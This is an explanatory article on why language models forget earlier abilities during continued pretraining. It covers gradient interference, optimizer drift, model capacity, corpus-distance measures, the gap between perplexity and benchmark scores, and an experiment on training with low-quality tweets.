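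In one experiment, researchers used OLMo-2 7B with its original web corpus and a collection of mathematical text. When the update came mostly from mathematics, the learning-rate limit for the web corpus was about a tenth of the limit for the other evaluation tasks. The researchers then trained the model for a billion tokens with various learning rates and data mixtures. MMLU scores held up best when the learning rate stayed below the limit, while GSM8K mathematics scores rose most when it went above. Some of the gain in mathematics seems to have depended on changes large enough to damage general knowledge.

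The curvature formula is accurate only for small changes. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual rise in loss when they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on program code. The predictions were close at low fine-tuning learning rates but usually too high at higher rates or after longer pretraining. In the three-word example, the curvature at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.014 nats for the first tenth of the switch, close to the true 0.011, but 1.43 nats for the complete switch, about twice the true 0.70. The formula is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

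In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) directly calculate how new training will change a model's predictions on the old data, before that training begins. Their method is exact if only a linear output layer is trained and the rest of the model stays fixed. For full training, it is again a local approximation. They find that forgetting is concentrated in a small number of directions, which fits the idea that a few steep directions account for most of the increase in the old loss.

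### Missing words and contradicted predictions

Part of the interference takes place in the model's output layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token, its *output embedding*. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of this embedding with h, its internal summary of the context, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for token t is

- (p_t − 1) × h if t is the token that actually comes next
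- p_t × h if another token comes next

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to t. Each training step moves against the gradient. A token's score therefore goes up when the token appears and down slightly when anything else does. In the original corpus these pushes roughly balance. If a token never appears in the new corpus, training only ever pushes its score down.

These pushes are tiny, since the model soon gives a missing token a very low probability. But most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. A small gradient that always points the same way therefore still produces a nearly full-size step. With Adam's standard settings, a steady gradient of one millionth produces 99% of a full step.

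In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested how much of the forgetting comes from this drift. They trained several models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured the rise in loss on English and code, then repeated the training with different groups of parameters frozen. Freezing the output-embedding parameters with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting across five combinations of model and learning rate, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings, which change only when a token appears, made almost no difference. Editing the embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the increase in loss, because they contained both the drift and changes that compensated for it, and an edit aimed at one disrupted the other.

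How much the loss on old text rises depends largely on how many of its familiar words are missing from the new data. Pythia 410M's loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.043 nats after training on mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. Han and colleagues also counted how often the correct token in the old test text was rare in each new corpus, and the count was lowest for mathematics and highest for Korean. The Korean results were unstable, however. Besides freezing, they tried raising a constant in Adam that damps small gradients, and this removed between 5% and 47% of Pythia 410M's forgetting across six runs. In the runs with the smallest reductions, the model had also learned less Korean.

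Missing words probably explain little of Gemma's decline, because SlimPajama is mostly English web text. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which make up much of the rest of the network, removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other, but both models then learned somewhat less. When the vocabulary is familiar, old and new abilities seem to depend on the same parameters, and it is harder to protect the old ones without limiting the new ones.

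The gradient formula also shows why contradicting a confident prediction can do so much damage. If a model gives "ball" a probability of 0.95 and the training text has "truncated icosahedron" instead, the training step pushes the score for "ball" down almost as hard as it pushes the score for the correct token up. If the model had spread its probability evenly over a hundred words, each wrong word would be pushed down only about a hundredth as hard.

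In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these cases "confident conflicts". They fine-tuned models on mathematical solutions written by a larger model, and in one test ignored tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty under the model being trained. Forgetting on their general benchmarks almost disappeared. Ignoring tokens also made the models learn less, which could explain some of the drop in forgetting, so they tried giving less weight to tokens where the model was confident.

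| Model | General average before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| GLM4 9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |

The two methods produced mathematics scores within 0.1 points of each other for Qwen and 0.7 for GLM. The weighting prevented most of Qwen's decline but only about a third of GLM's, so confident conflicts are unlikely to be the only cause. These models were trained on a small set of worked solutions. The new text in continued pretraining is far more varied, and such conflicts may be a smaller share of it.

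### When a model runs out of room

Even with perfect training, a model can store only a limited amount of information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for modern language models. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could hold between 1.5 and 3 megabytes.

Marek and colleagues trained models of this size on different mixtures of English and Spanish web text until the models stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages, so the models evidently lacked the capacity for both. The researchers then trained two of their pretrained models further on Spanish. One had been pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the other on 17,000, or 100 billion tokens in all. To protect the models' English, they used a form of replay that penalised changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model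 improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, while the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

In further tests, models of the same size forgot more after longer pretraining, and among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. Neither result proves that capacity is the cause, since longer pretraining also increases the curvature of the loss on the old data, and the larger models needed less training to reach the same loss. Better evidence comes from the runs with a strong penalty on forgetting, where some small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, they all reached it but forgot a great deal.

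A model can also forget earlier tasks when it has enough capacity to retain them. Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Training on each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, generated by the model itself, it retained all four. The model therefore had enough capacity for all the tasks, but without those examples nothing in the training rewarded it for retaining the earlier ones.

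The results of Bae and colleagues are consistent with an effect of pretraining tokens per parameter. Gemma had seen more than a thousand tokens per parameter, Pythia about 300 and TinyLlama about 100. Gemma lost the most, possibly because it had less spare capacity, while TinyLlama gained. But the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in their data, so it can't establish this explanation, and most of the models Marek and colleagues studied were much smaller, with at most 46 million parameters.

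### Does a larger model forget less?

More parameters could reduce forgetting even in a model with spare capacity, because unrelated updates are less likely to interfere with each other. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured this interference in models of different sizes, trained from scratch on ordinary text. Every 100 batches, they inserted 100 examples of an artificial task, comparing pairs of tokens according to a made-up order. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the artificial task. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

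In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine averaged 0.10 and varied by about 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was almost zero and varied by about 0.02. A positive average should help the task if anything, but the small model's value varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the parameters that the task relied on. The larger models kept more of what they had learned between insertions, partly because two random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions.

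The experiment is a good test of interference, but Huang and colleagues used the same corpus of ordinary text throughout and did not test models that had been trained for an unusually long time.

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, by Harwani and Zheng (2026), does involve a change of corpus, but it is mainly about the reverse effect, that of early training on later learning. They trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters in two halves. In the first half, each model trained on either English or another kind of text: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all the models trained on three parts English to one part of the other text. At every size, the models that had started on other text ended with a higher loss on English.

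Harwani and Zheng attribute this to limited capacity, but a simpler explanation could be the amount of English in the training data. The models that started with English spent 87.5% of their training on it, and the others only 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for the models to largely stop improving, which would reduce the effect of this difference. Yet the largest model processed only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter in total, much less than the 20 tokens per parameter that left room for Spanish in Marek and colleagues' experiment, so it seems unlikely that the model had run out of capacity.

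Harwani and Zheng found a benefit from size in small image classifiers, where early training on randomly labelled pictures harmed narrow networks much more than wide ones. The wide networks generally reused fewer of the same units for the later task. The language models showed no such improvement with size, but Harwani and Zheng gave the larger ones more data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size. In an appendix, some 100-million-parameter models badly forgot the earlier text when the second half of training included none of it. Including a little of the later text from the beginning reduced the models' combined loss on both kinds of text.

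Larger models forgot less in the Korean experiments by Han and colleagues. After 40 million tokens, the loss on English and code had risen by 0.473 nats in Pythia 1.4B and by 0.101 in Pythia 12B. Some of this advantage was only a delay, since in a longer run the 12B model's forgetting grew from 0.044 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.076 after 160 million. The models also trained at different learning rates, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference came from size.

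*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on specialist fields, and larger models forgot only slightly less. Extra parameters may help most when a model is very small or has little spare capacity. Beyond that, a larger model trained only on new text still has nothing to keep its old predictions in place.

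## What corpus distance and perplexity say about benchmark scores

Continued pretraining is expensive, so it would help to know beforehand whether it will damage a model. Researchers have tried two easy-to-measure warning signs: the distance between the original and new corpora, which they can compute before training, and the loss, which they already record during training. Both provide some information about forgetting. But Gemma's benchmark scores fell while its loss on the new corpus improved, and other experiments help explain how that can happen.

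### Measuring the distance between two corpora

Many distance measures start from text embeddings. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and documents about similar things get similar lists. Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, embedded samples of two corpora and calculated two distances between them. The first is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, in its simplest form:

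MMD = ‖μ_C − μ_D‖²

Here μ_C and μ_D are the average embeddings of corpus C and corpus D, so the formula gives the squared distance between the two averages. A corpus that is half physics and half poetry could have the same average as a corpus about neither, and this distance would then be zero. The *Fréchet distance* adds a term for how the embeddings spread around their average:

FD = ‖μ_C − μ_D‖² + tr(Σ_C + Σ_D − 2√(Σ_C Σ_D))

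Σ_C and Σ_D are covariance matrices, which describe how much each number in the embeddings varies and which numbers vary together. tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If an embedding were a single number, the extra term would be the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Two corpora with averages of 0.1 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5 would then have a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.04 and a Fréchet distance of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

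These figures have no natural scale, so it is hard to say whether 0.13 is large. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares the average embeddings of web text from different years. It finds that a single corpus drifted over time by as much as two web corpora, DCLM and Nemotron, differed from each other in 2013. Two web corpora can therefore be some distance apart just because their pages date from different years.

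Another option is to measure the starting model's loss on the new corpus. This doesn't require the original corpus, so anyone can do it for Gemma or Llama. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis, 2026) uses this loss as a stand-in for distribution shift in experiments with small Pythia models and six corpora. However, a high loss may only reflect the new text's entropy. A list of random telephone numbers would give any model a high loss, and further training would hardly reduce it. In the Pythia experiments, a higher starting loss did not always lead to a larger improvement.

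Different measures can also rank the same corpora differently. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested whether corpus distance predicts the benefit of adding specialist text during pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. Of their five measures, three compared the frequencies of words, word pairs and word triples, one was a similarity score called MAUVE, and one tested how easily a classifier could tell the corpora apart. When they varied only the share of Japanese in the pretraining text, all five measures correlated strongly with the benefit. But when they compared a general corpus with chemistry, sheet music in text form and mathematical proofs, which of the three was closest depended on the measure.

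Only the loss after fine-tuning on each specialist corpus ranked the three correctly, and measuring that loss requires doing the fine-tuning. Three corpora are also a weak test, because a random ranking would be right one time in six. Still, the disagreement is a reason to distrust a single distance score when the corpora differ in many ways.

### When training on similar text makes a model worse

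Öncel and colleagues found that further training on text similar to what a model had already seen often made the model worse at predicting that kind of text.

They tested three sizes of GPT-2, as well as OLMo-1B and LLaMA-7B. For each model they had the original training corpus or an open imitation of it, so they could measure its distance from the new text. The new text came from M2D2, a collection of more than 200 subject areas drawn from Wikipedia and scientific papers. They trained each model on one subject at a time, for one pass through the text, and compared its perplexity on held-out text from that subject before and after. They report results for 20 subjects, ten from each source.

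Training on the scientific subjects, such as nuclear physics and superconductivity, which were further from the original corpora, always improved perplexity, while training on the closer Wikipedia subjects made it worse. For some of the Wikipedia subjects, including agriculture, the GPT-2 models' loss rose even on the first 3% of the training text, which they had already read. Perplexity changed less in larger models, both when it improved and when it worsened.

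Öncel and colleagues compared OLMo-1B's perplexity on individual tokens before and after training. Whatever subject it was trained on, the model became much worse at predicting single and double line breaks, which make up a substantial share of the tokens. Training on high-energy physics improved its predictions of "asymptotic" and "projections" but worsened those of "specifically" and "complete".

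If the model gets worse at predicting line breaks whatever the subject of the new corpus, distance from the original corpus may determine how much the model improves on other tokens, but it probably doesn't cause the line-break errors. Suppose worse predictions of line breaks always add 0.05 nats to the average loss. On a physics corpus where learning the technical vocabulary lowers the loss by 0.30 nats, the loss would still fall by 0.25 nats overall. On a Wikipedia corpus where the model can gain only 0.02 nats elsewhere, the loss would rise by 0.03 nats.

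It is unclear why a model would get worse at predicting line breaks in the text it is training on. One possibility is that the training and evaluation programs split or joined documents differently. Too high a learning rate probably caused Gemma's later decline on SlimPajama, but it is a less plausible explanation here because Öncel and colleagues used rates between 0.000005 and 0.00005, compared with 0.0002 for Gemma.

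Formatting can greatly affect perplexity. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code. One model had a perplexity of 14 on a set of academic papers and 391,171 on a second, overlapping set. It would have scored roughly 50,000 by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Magnusson and colleagues warn that such sets can differ because of how the text was processed, even when the writing is similar. They also found that a few very common strings account for most of the loss, so a change in average perplexity may reflect layout more than knowledge.

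Öncel and colleagues plotted the 20 subjects with the most extreme improvements and declines, which probably exaggerates the pattern. A typical subject may improve or decline much less. Also, all the text close to the original corpus came from Wikipedia and all the distant text came from scientific papers, and these sources differ in other ways besides distance.

The results show that a nearby corpus isn't necessarily safe, but they don't contradict the finding that distant text causes more forgetting. Öncel and colleagues tested each model only on the subject it had just trained on, so a model that improved at nuclear physics could have forgotten a good deal about other subjects. Because they measured only perplexity, it is unknown whether the Wikipedia-trained models would have scored lower on a benchmark.

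### Predicting the loss on the original corpus

Counting tokens can give a rough warning of forgetting. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the percentage of positions in the old test text where the correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. Computing it requires only a tokenizer and samples of both kinds of text.

For Pythia 410M, the deficiency was 33.9% for mathematics, 55.9% for code and 63.2% for Korean, the same order as the rise in loss. The order also matched for Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, but the percentages do not indicate how large the rise will be. For Qwen, the deficiency was almost the same for mathematics (50.6%) and code (52.5%), yet loss on the old data rose by 0.026 nats after training on mathematics and by 0.181 after code, seven times as much. The learning rates also differed between these runs, which may explain part of the gap.

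A more precise forecast is possible once some training has taken place. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, describe the loss at step t as

L(t) = L_base(t) + B × [1 − (1 + E × S)^(−β)]

L_base is the loss the model would have reached if it had continued training on its original corpus. The extra term is the effect of the distribution shift. S is the sum of the learning rates at every step since the change of corpus, and B, E and β are constants that the researchers fit to measured losses. The extra term is zero at the moment of the change because S is zero. For loss on the original corpus, the term then rises towards B, steeply at first and more slowly later.

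Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, a general web corpus, and then on a corpus rich in specialist knowledge. They fitted a formula that matched the loss on both corpora throughout training and predicted the loss curves for learning-rate schedules not used in the fit. When they used legal text as the second corpus instead, which is less like FineWeb, the loss on FineWeb rose more sharply. This supports the claim that a more distant corpus causes more forgetting, at least when forgetting is measured by the loss on the original text.

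Under the formula, the loss on the original corpus can rise permanently, or it can rise and then fall again. It can fall below its starting value only if the shift is weak or the model had not finished learning from that corpus. The formula predicts only losses, and finding out which outcome will occur requires fitting its constants to real training runs, because they can't be calculated from embeddings alone.

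### How a lower loss can go with a lower score

There is good evidence that loss comes close to determining benchmark accuracy when the training data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues describe a 2025 finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer, but only if they were trained on the same data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of expanding the dataset, also fall on a single curve relating validation loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

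Continued pretraining on a different corpus changes the training data, and loss is less closely related to benchmark scores when models are trained on different data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares open models and finds that some with the same average loss have different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) also finds that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse which of two training corpora seems better.

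Loss and accuracy diverge partly because multiple-choice scoring compares the right answer with the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right ending of a HellaSwag item a log-probability of −20 and the highest-scoring wrong ending −21. Further training raises these to −18 and −17. The right ending has become more probable, so the loss on it has fallen, but the model now chooses the wrong one.

The opposite can also happen. If the two values become −22 and −26, the loss on the right ending is higher, but the gap between it and the wrong ending is wider. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this for ordinary language models that had begun to overfit. Their validation loss was rising, yet the gap between right and wrong answers kept widening and their benchmark scores kept improving.

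Perplexity and accuracy can rank two models differently on the same test data because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is. On 100 questions with two options each, one model might get 80 right and always give its chosen option a probability of 0.99, while another gets 70 right and always gives its choice 0.6. The first model's average loss is 0.93 nats, almost all of it from its 20 confident mistakes, and the second model's is 0.63, so choosing by perplexity would favour the less accurate model. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen enough to match the rise in confidence.

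### Losing the ability to answer from a prompt

Few-shot tests also require in-context learning, the ability to infer from solved examples what kind of answer should come next. A model can retain knowledge of a subject and still score badly because it has become worse at following the examples.

*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt depends on its pretraining corpus, and that lower perplexity does not always come with higher accuracy. The researchers trained seven versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, from scratch on different types of text. The version trained on posts from online communities had a perplexity of 171 on a mixed validation set, the second lowest of the seven. Given 70 solved examples, it classified only 58% of film reviews correctly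 as positive or negative, where always choosing the more common label gives 50%. A version trained on a much smaller collection of public datasets had a perplexity of 226 but classified 70% correctly.

The community model did better without the examples, at 69%. On a test of sorting news headlines by topic, it scored 38 without examples and 11 with them. It evidently had some relevant knowledge but could not use it in a few-shot prompt. The differences between the models were also much smaller after fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues also found that a corpus of online questions and answers and a corpus of encyclopedia articles each produced little few-shot ability alone, but did produce it when combined.

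Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, found a similar split after continued pretraining. They trained LLaMA-7B further on medical abstracts, financial news or court opinions. They then tested it on tasks from the same field, both with prompts alone and after fine-tuning on each task, and used "knowledge probes" to check for facts from the field.

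| Test | Medicine, before | Medicine, after | Finance, before | Finance, after | Law, before | Law, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 44.2 | 41.7 | 58.6 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 64.2 | 66.5 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| Knowledge probes | 36.5 | 36.9 | – | – | 45.0 | 45.6 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model learned about each field but became much worse at answering prompts. The fine-tuning results support the first claim, and the half-point gains on the knowledge probes are weak additional evidence for it. The second claim is somewhat overstated, because the average prompting score fell by only 2.5 points in medicine and 1.0 in finance, and it rose in law. Some drops were larger, however. The score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell from 59.6 to 52.6, and LLaMA-13B's average on the medical tasks fell from 48.6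 to 44.7.

They suspect that text from a single field has too little variety, so the model sees few passages in which an answer follows a question or instruction. To test a remedy, they added exercises that a program made from the text. For example, it paired a request for a summary with the document's title as the answer, or turned two sentences joined by "therefore" into a question about whether one follows from the other. Training on this version raised the prompting scores to 44.3 in medicine, 60.0 in finance and 37.0 in law, all above the starting model, though barely in medicine.

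Training on general instructions and answers, with no text from the field, gave scores of 43.3, 62.2 and 37.8. In finance and law, these were higher than the scores from the specialist exercises. Much of the prompting score in those fields therefore seems to depend on how well the model handles questions, so a fall in the score is weak evidence that the model has lost specialist knowledge.

### Learning a language with and without English

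In the studies by Shin and Cheng, the models that performed differently had also trained on very different text. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, compared models trained on more similar text. They trained English-centred models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian for 10,000 steps, with either 20% English in the training text or none.

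They also built Copain, a test of in-context learning that doesn't depend on any particular language. It shows the model several short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list. The model has to infer the rule from these examples and pick the right item from a new list. In one task the right item is always the largest number, and in another it is the only even one. The accuracy columns below show the average on multiple-choice benchmarks in the new language.

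| Model | Perplexity: start | with English | without | Accuracy: start | with English | without | Copain: start | with English | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 23.64 | 3.35 | 3.58 | 27.4 | 34.1 | 28.9 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 13.66 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 29.5 | 42.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 2.28 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 46.0 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 43.6 |
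| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.18 | 1.73 | 1.82 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 4.36 | 2.09 | 2.12 | 32.5 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 6.27 | 3.25 | 3.05 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 44.7 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

The versions trained with and without English predicted the new language about equally well, and in three of the six cases the one without English had the lower perplexity. But the version with English always scored higher on the benchmarks, even though these were not in English. In Basque, Llama 2 7B gained almost 7 points with English and only 1.5 without. Without English, the model's Copain score fell by more than half, so it had probably become much worse at using the examples in the benchmark prompts, which may explain the gap.

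A model's starting perplexity on the new language partly predicts how much its benchmark score will drop. Among the four models trained on Basque without English, those with the highest starting perplexity lost the most on Copain. Llama 2 7B started at 23.64 and lost almost 25 points, while Llama 3.1 8B started at 2.18 and had no measurable loss. The comparison is rough because the models use different tokenizers. Arabic is an exception to the pattern, since Llama 2 7B started at only 4.36 on it but lost 21 points, more than it lost on Indonesian, where it started at 6.27.

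The problem showed up much earlier on Copain, a small test of in-context learning, than on the benchmarks. When Llama 2 7B trained on Basque alone, its Copain score dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and then recovered slowly. Its benchmark scores separated from the other version's only after about 3,000 steps, and the two versions' perplexity curves looked alike throughout. Elhady and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the answer labels in the benchmark prompts, and in the Basque-only version it jumped at the same time as Copain fell. Running a test like Copain every few steps could therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show in the loss on the new corpus.

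Elhady and colleagues report that the model trained without English moved further from its starting parameters in the first 10 steps than the model trained with English did in all 10,000. The learning rate was supposed to rise gradually over the first 1,000 steps, so at step 10 it should have been about 1% of its maximum. Leaving out the English, which was one-fifth of the text, seems unlikely to cause such a difference by itself. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed to the early collapse, so the experiment is worth repeating.

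Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* that a model's style can also change faster than its knowledge. They trained eight Qwen models on German medical text, merged 18 checkpoints of each with the original model to preserve its ability to follow instructions, and tested the merged models. Another language model compared the answers to open-ended medical questions. Its preference for the new models reached 90% of the total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion to reach 90% of its gain.

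The early gains came largely from clearer and more engaging answers, while ratings of factual accuracy kept improving until the end. Only six models had usable estimates for both measures, and the difference in speed was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But on HealthBench, which scores health conversations against criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models ended above their starting scores. Judging the training only by which answers were preferred would have been too optimistic for the other six.

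### Predicting benchmark scores directly

Since neither the distance between corpora nor the loss reliably predicts accuracy, some researchers compare the training text with the benchmark itself. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, count how often each word occurs in both and calculate

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the corpus. A low value means that the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus.

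They trained models from scratch on several web corpora, and the corpus with the lower value generally produced the better score, even when this went against the corpora's reputations. FineWeb-Edu, whose creators selected pages for educational value, produced the best scores on both ARC sets, but the older C4 matched HellaSwag and PIQA more closely and produced higher scores than FineWeb-Edu on them.

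Kim and colleagues then kept only the documents from one corpus that best matched seven chosen benchmarks. Across five versions, from the full corpus down to the best-matching 20%, average accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each bit the measure fell. Accuracy on four other benchmarks, including LAMBADA and BoolQ, showed no trend. Choosing text that resembles a test can therefore raise the score on that test without making the model better in general. Likewise, a new corpus that resembles a test less than the original did could lower the score without a comparable loss of general ability.

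That might explain part of Gemma's drop on the ARC science questions, but nobody outside Google can compare the word frequencies in Gemma's original corpus with those in the new one. Kim and colleagues also trained all their models from scratch. A further-trained model keeps much of what it learned before, so the new corpus's word frequencies could affect it much less.

Gradient interference can help identify which individual answers a model will lose. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) takes the benchmark questions whose gradients conflict with those of the new task, ranks them by the strength of the conflict and counts how many the model forgets. Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the MMLU questions with the strongest conflict and 1.4% of those with the weakest. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 23.2% and 1.0%. Gradient interference is much more specific than a corpus distance, but measuring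 it requires access to the model's parameters and a separate gradient for every question, and the gradients change during training.

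## Further training on low-quality text

Bae and colleagues suspected that SlimPajama was lower in quality than the text Google had used to train Gemma, but the two corpora probably also differed in topic, source and formatting. To test the effect of quality fairly, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on good text and another on bad text, using the same settings and equal amounts of text from the same source. They would also need to train a third copy on ordinary text, because further training on any text can harm a model.

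Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used a fairly similar design. They trained chat models on either short viral tweets or long tweets that nobody had liked. The viral tweets made the models worse at reasoning and at finding information in long texts. A later revision of the paper added more controls, which considerably change how these results should be interpreted.

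### What counts as quality

Researchers define text quality in different ways. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve et al., 2025) lists three common criteria: fluent language, long-form text, and informative, textbook-like content. Web corpora are too large for people to rate, so researchers usually use a classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational web pages are. DCLM's was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from chatbot training examples and highly upvoted answers on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum.

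These definitions of quality can lead to different results. Seto and colleagues built two filters for French web text, one from DCLM's examples and one from FineWeb-Edu's ratings, and trained a model from scratch on the text each filter kept. The DCLM filter improved benchmark scores, but the FineWeb-Edu filter did no better than unfiltered text, perhaps because Seto and colleagues set a low threshold for "educational".

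A high rating from such a classifier means only that a page resembles the classifier's training examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that this kind of filtering raises benchmark scores without necessarily making the model better at predicting the high-quality examples. Filtering also changes the mix of topics and styles in the training data, so it always causes some distribution shift.

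### The tweet experiment

Xing and colleagues took a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the *engagement* definition, a junk tweet has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The matching control tweets have more than 100 tokens and no engagement.

The *semantic* definition is based on a tweet's content. GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets as junk if they contained material such as conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam or boasts about exotic holidays, and as high-quality if they were accurate, thoughtful or educational. Three human annotators using the same rubric agreed with 76% of its labels on a sample where guessing would give about 50%.

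Each training set had 1.22 million tokens, the total available from long tweets that drew little engagement. Xing and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on these sets: Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B. They trained each model to predict the next token in its tweets, repeating the data three times, and then trained it on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. As a baseline, they trained a copy of each model on the Alpaca examples but no tweets.

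The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. It includes two ARC-Challenge tests, one in which the model reasoned step by step in writing and one that scored its answers directly. RULER tests whether the model can find or combine pieces of information hidden in long filler text, here about 4,000 tokens. HH-RLHF and AdvBench consist of harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded how risky the model's responses were, so lower scores are better on those two.

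| Further training on | ARC, with reasoning | ARC, direct | RULER | HH-RLHF risk | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77.2 | 47.5 | 93.9 | 57.2 | 61.4 |
| long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
| C4 web text | 66.6 | 45.2 | 90.3 | 62.8 | 75.2 |
| random tweets | 66.8 | 42.3 | 76.4 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| short, viral tweets | 57.2 | 41.6 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 88.8 |

Training on the viral tweets lowered Llama's score on ARC with reasoning by 20 points. Training on the same amount of C4, which is ordinary filtered web text, lowered it by 10.6 points, so more than half of the drop occurs even without junk text. C4 also raised AdvBench risk half as much as the tweets did, but it lowered the RULER score by only 3.6 points, compared with 22.9 for the tweets.

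Xing and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between the two sets of tweets, where the gap on ARC is 14.9 points. This makes the viral tweets look worse than a comparison with C4 does, where the gap is 9.4 points, because the long, ignored tweets harmed ARC reasoning less than C4 did. With 1,172 questions, the standard error is at most 2.9 points, so even the 9.4-point gap is too large to be sampling noise.

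The random tweets are perhaps the most useful control, since they resemble what a company would get by scraping the site. They did no more harm to ARC reasoning than C4 did, but they account for 17.5 of the 22.9 points lost on RULER. Half of all the tweets have fewer than 30 tokens. Text this short gives a model no practice at connecting things thousands of tokens apart. Even if the training software joins many tweets into one long sequence, the earlier tweets don't help predict the later ones, so the model may learn to ignore distant text.

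### Mixtures of good and bad tweets

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on mixtures of junk and control tweets. If junk causes the damage, mixtures with a larger share of junk should cause more damage.

| Share of junk | ARC with reasoning, engagement | RULER, engagement | ARC with reasoning, semantic | RULER, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
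| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
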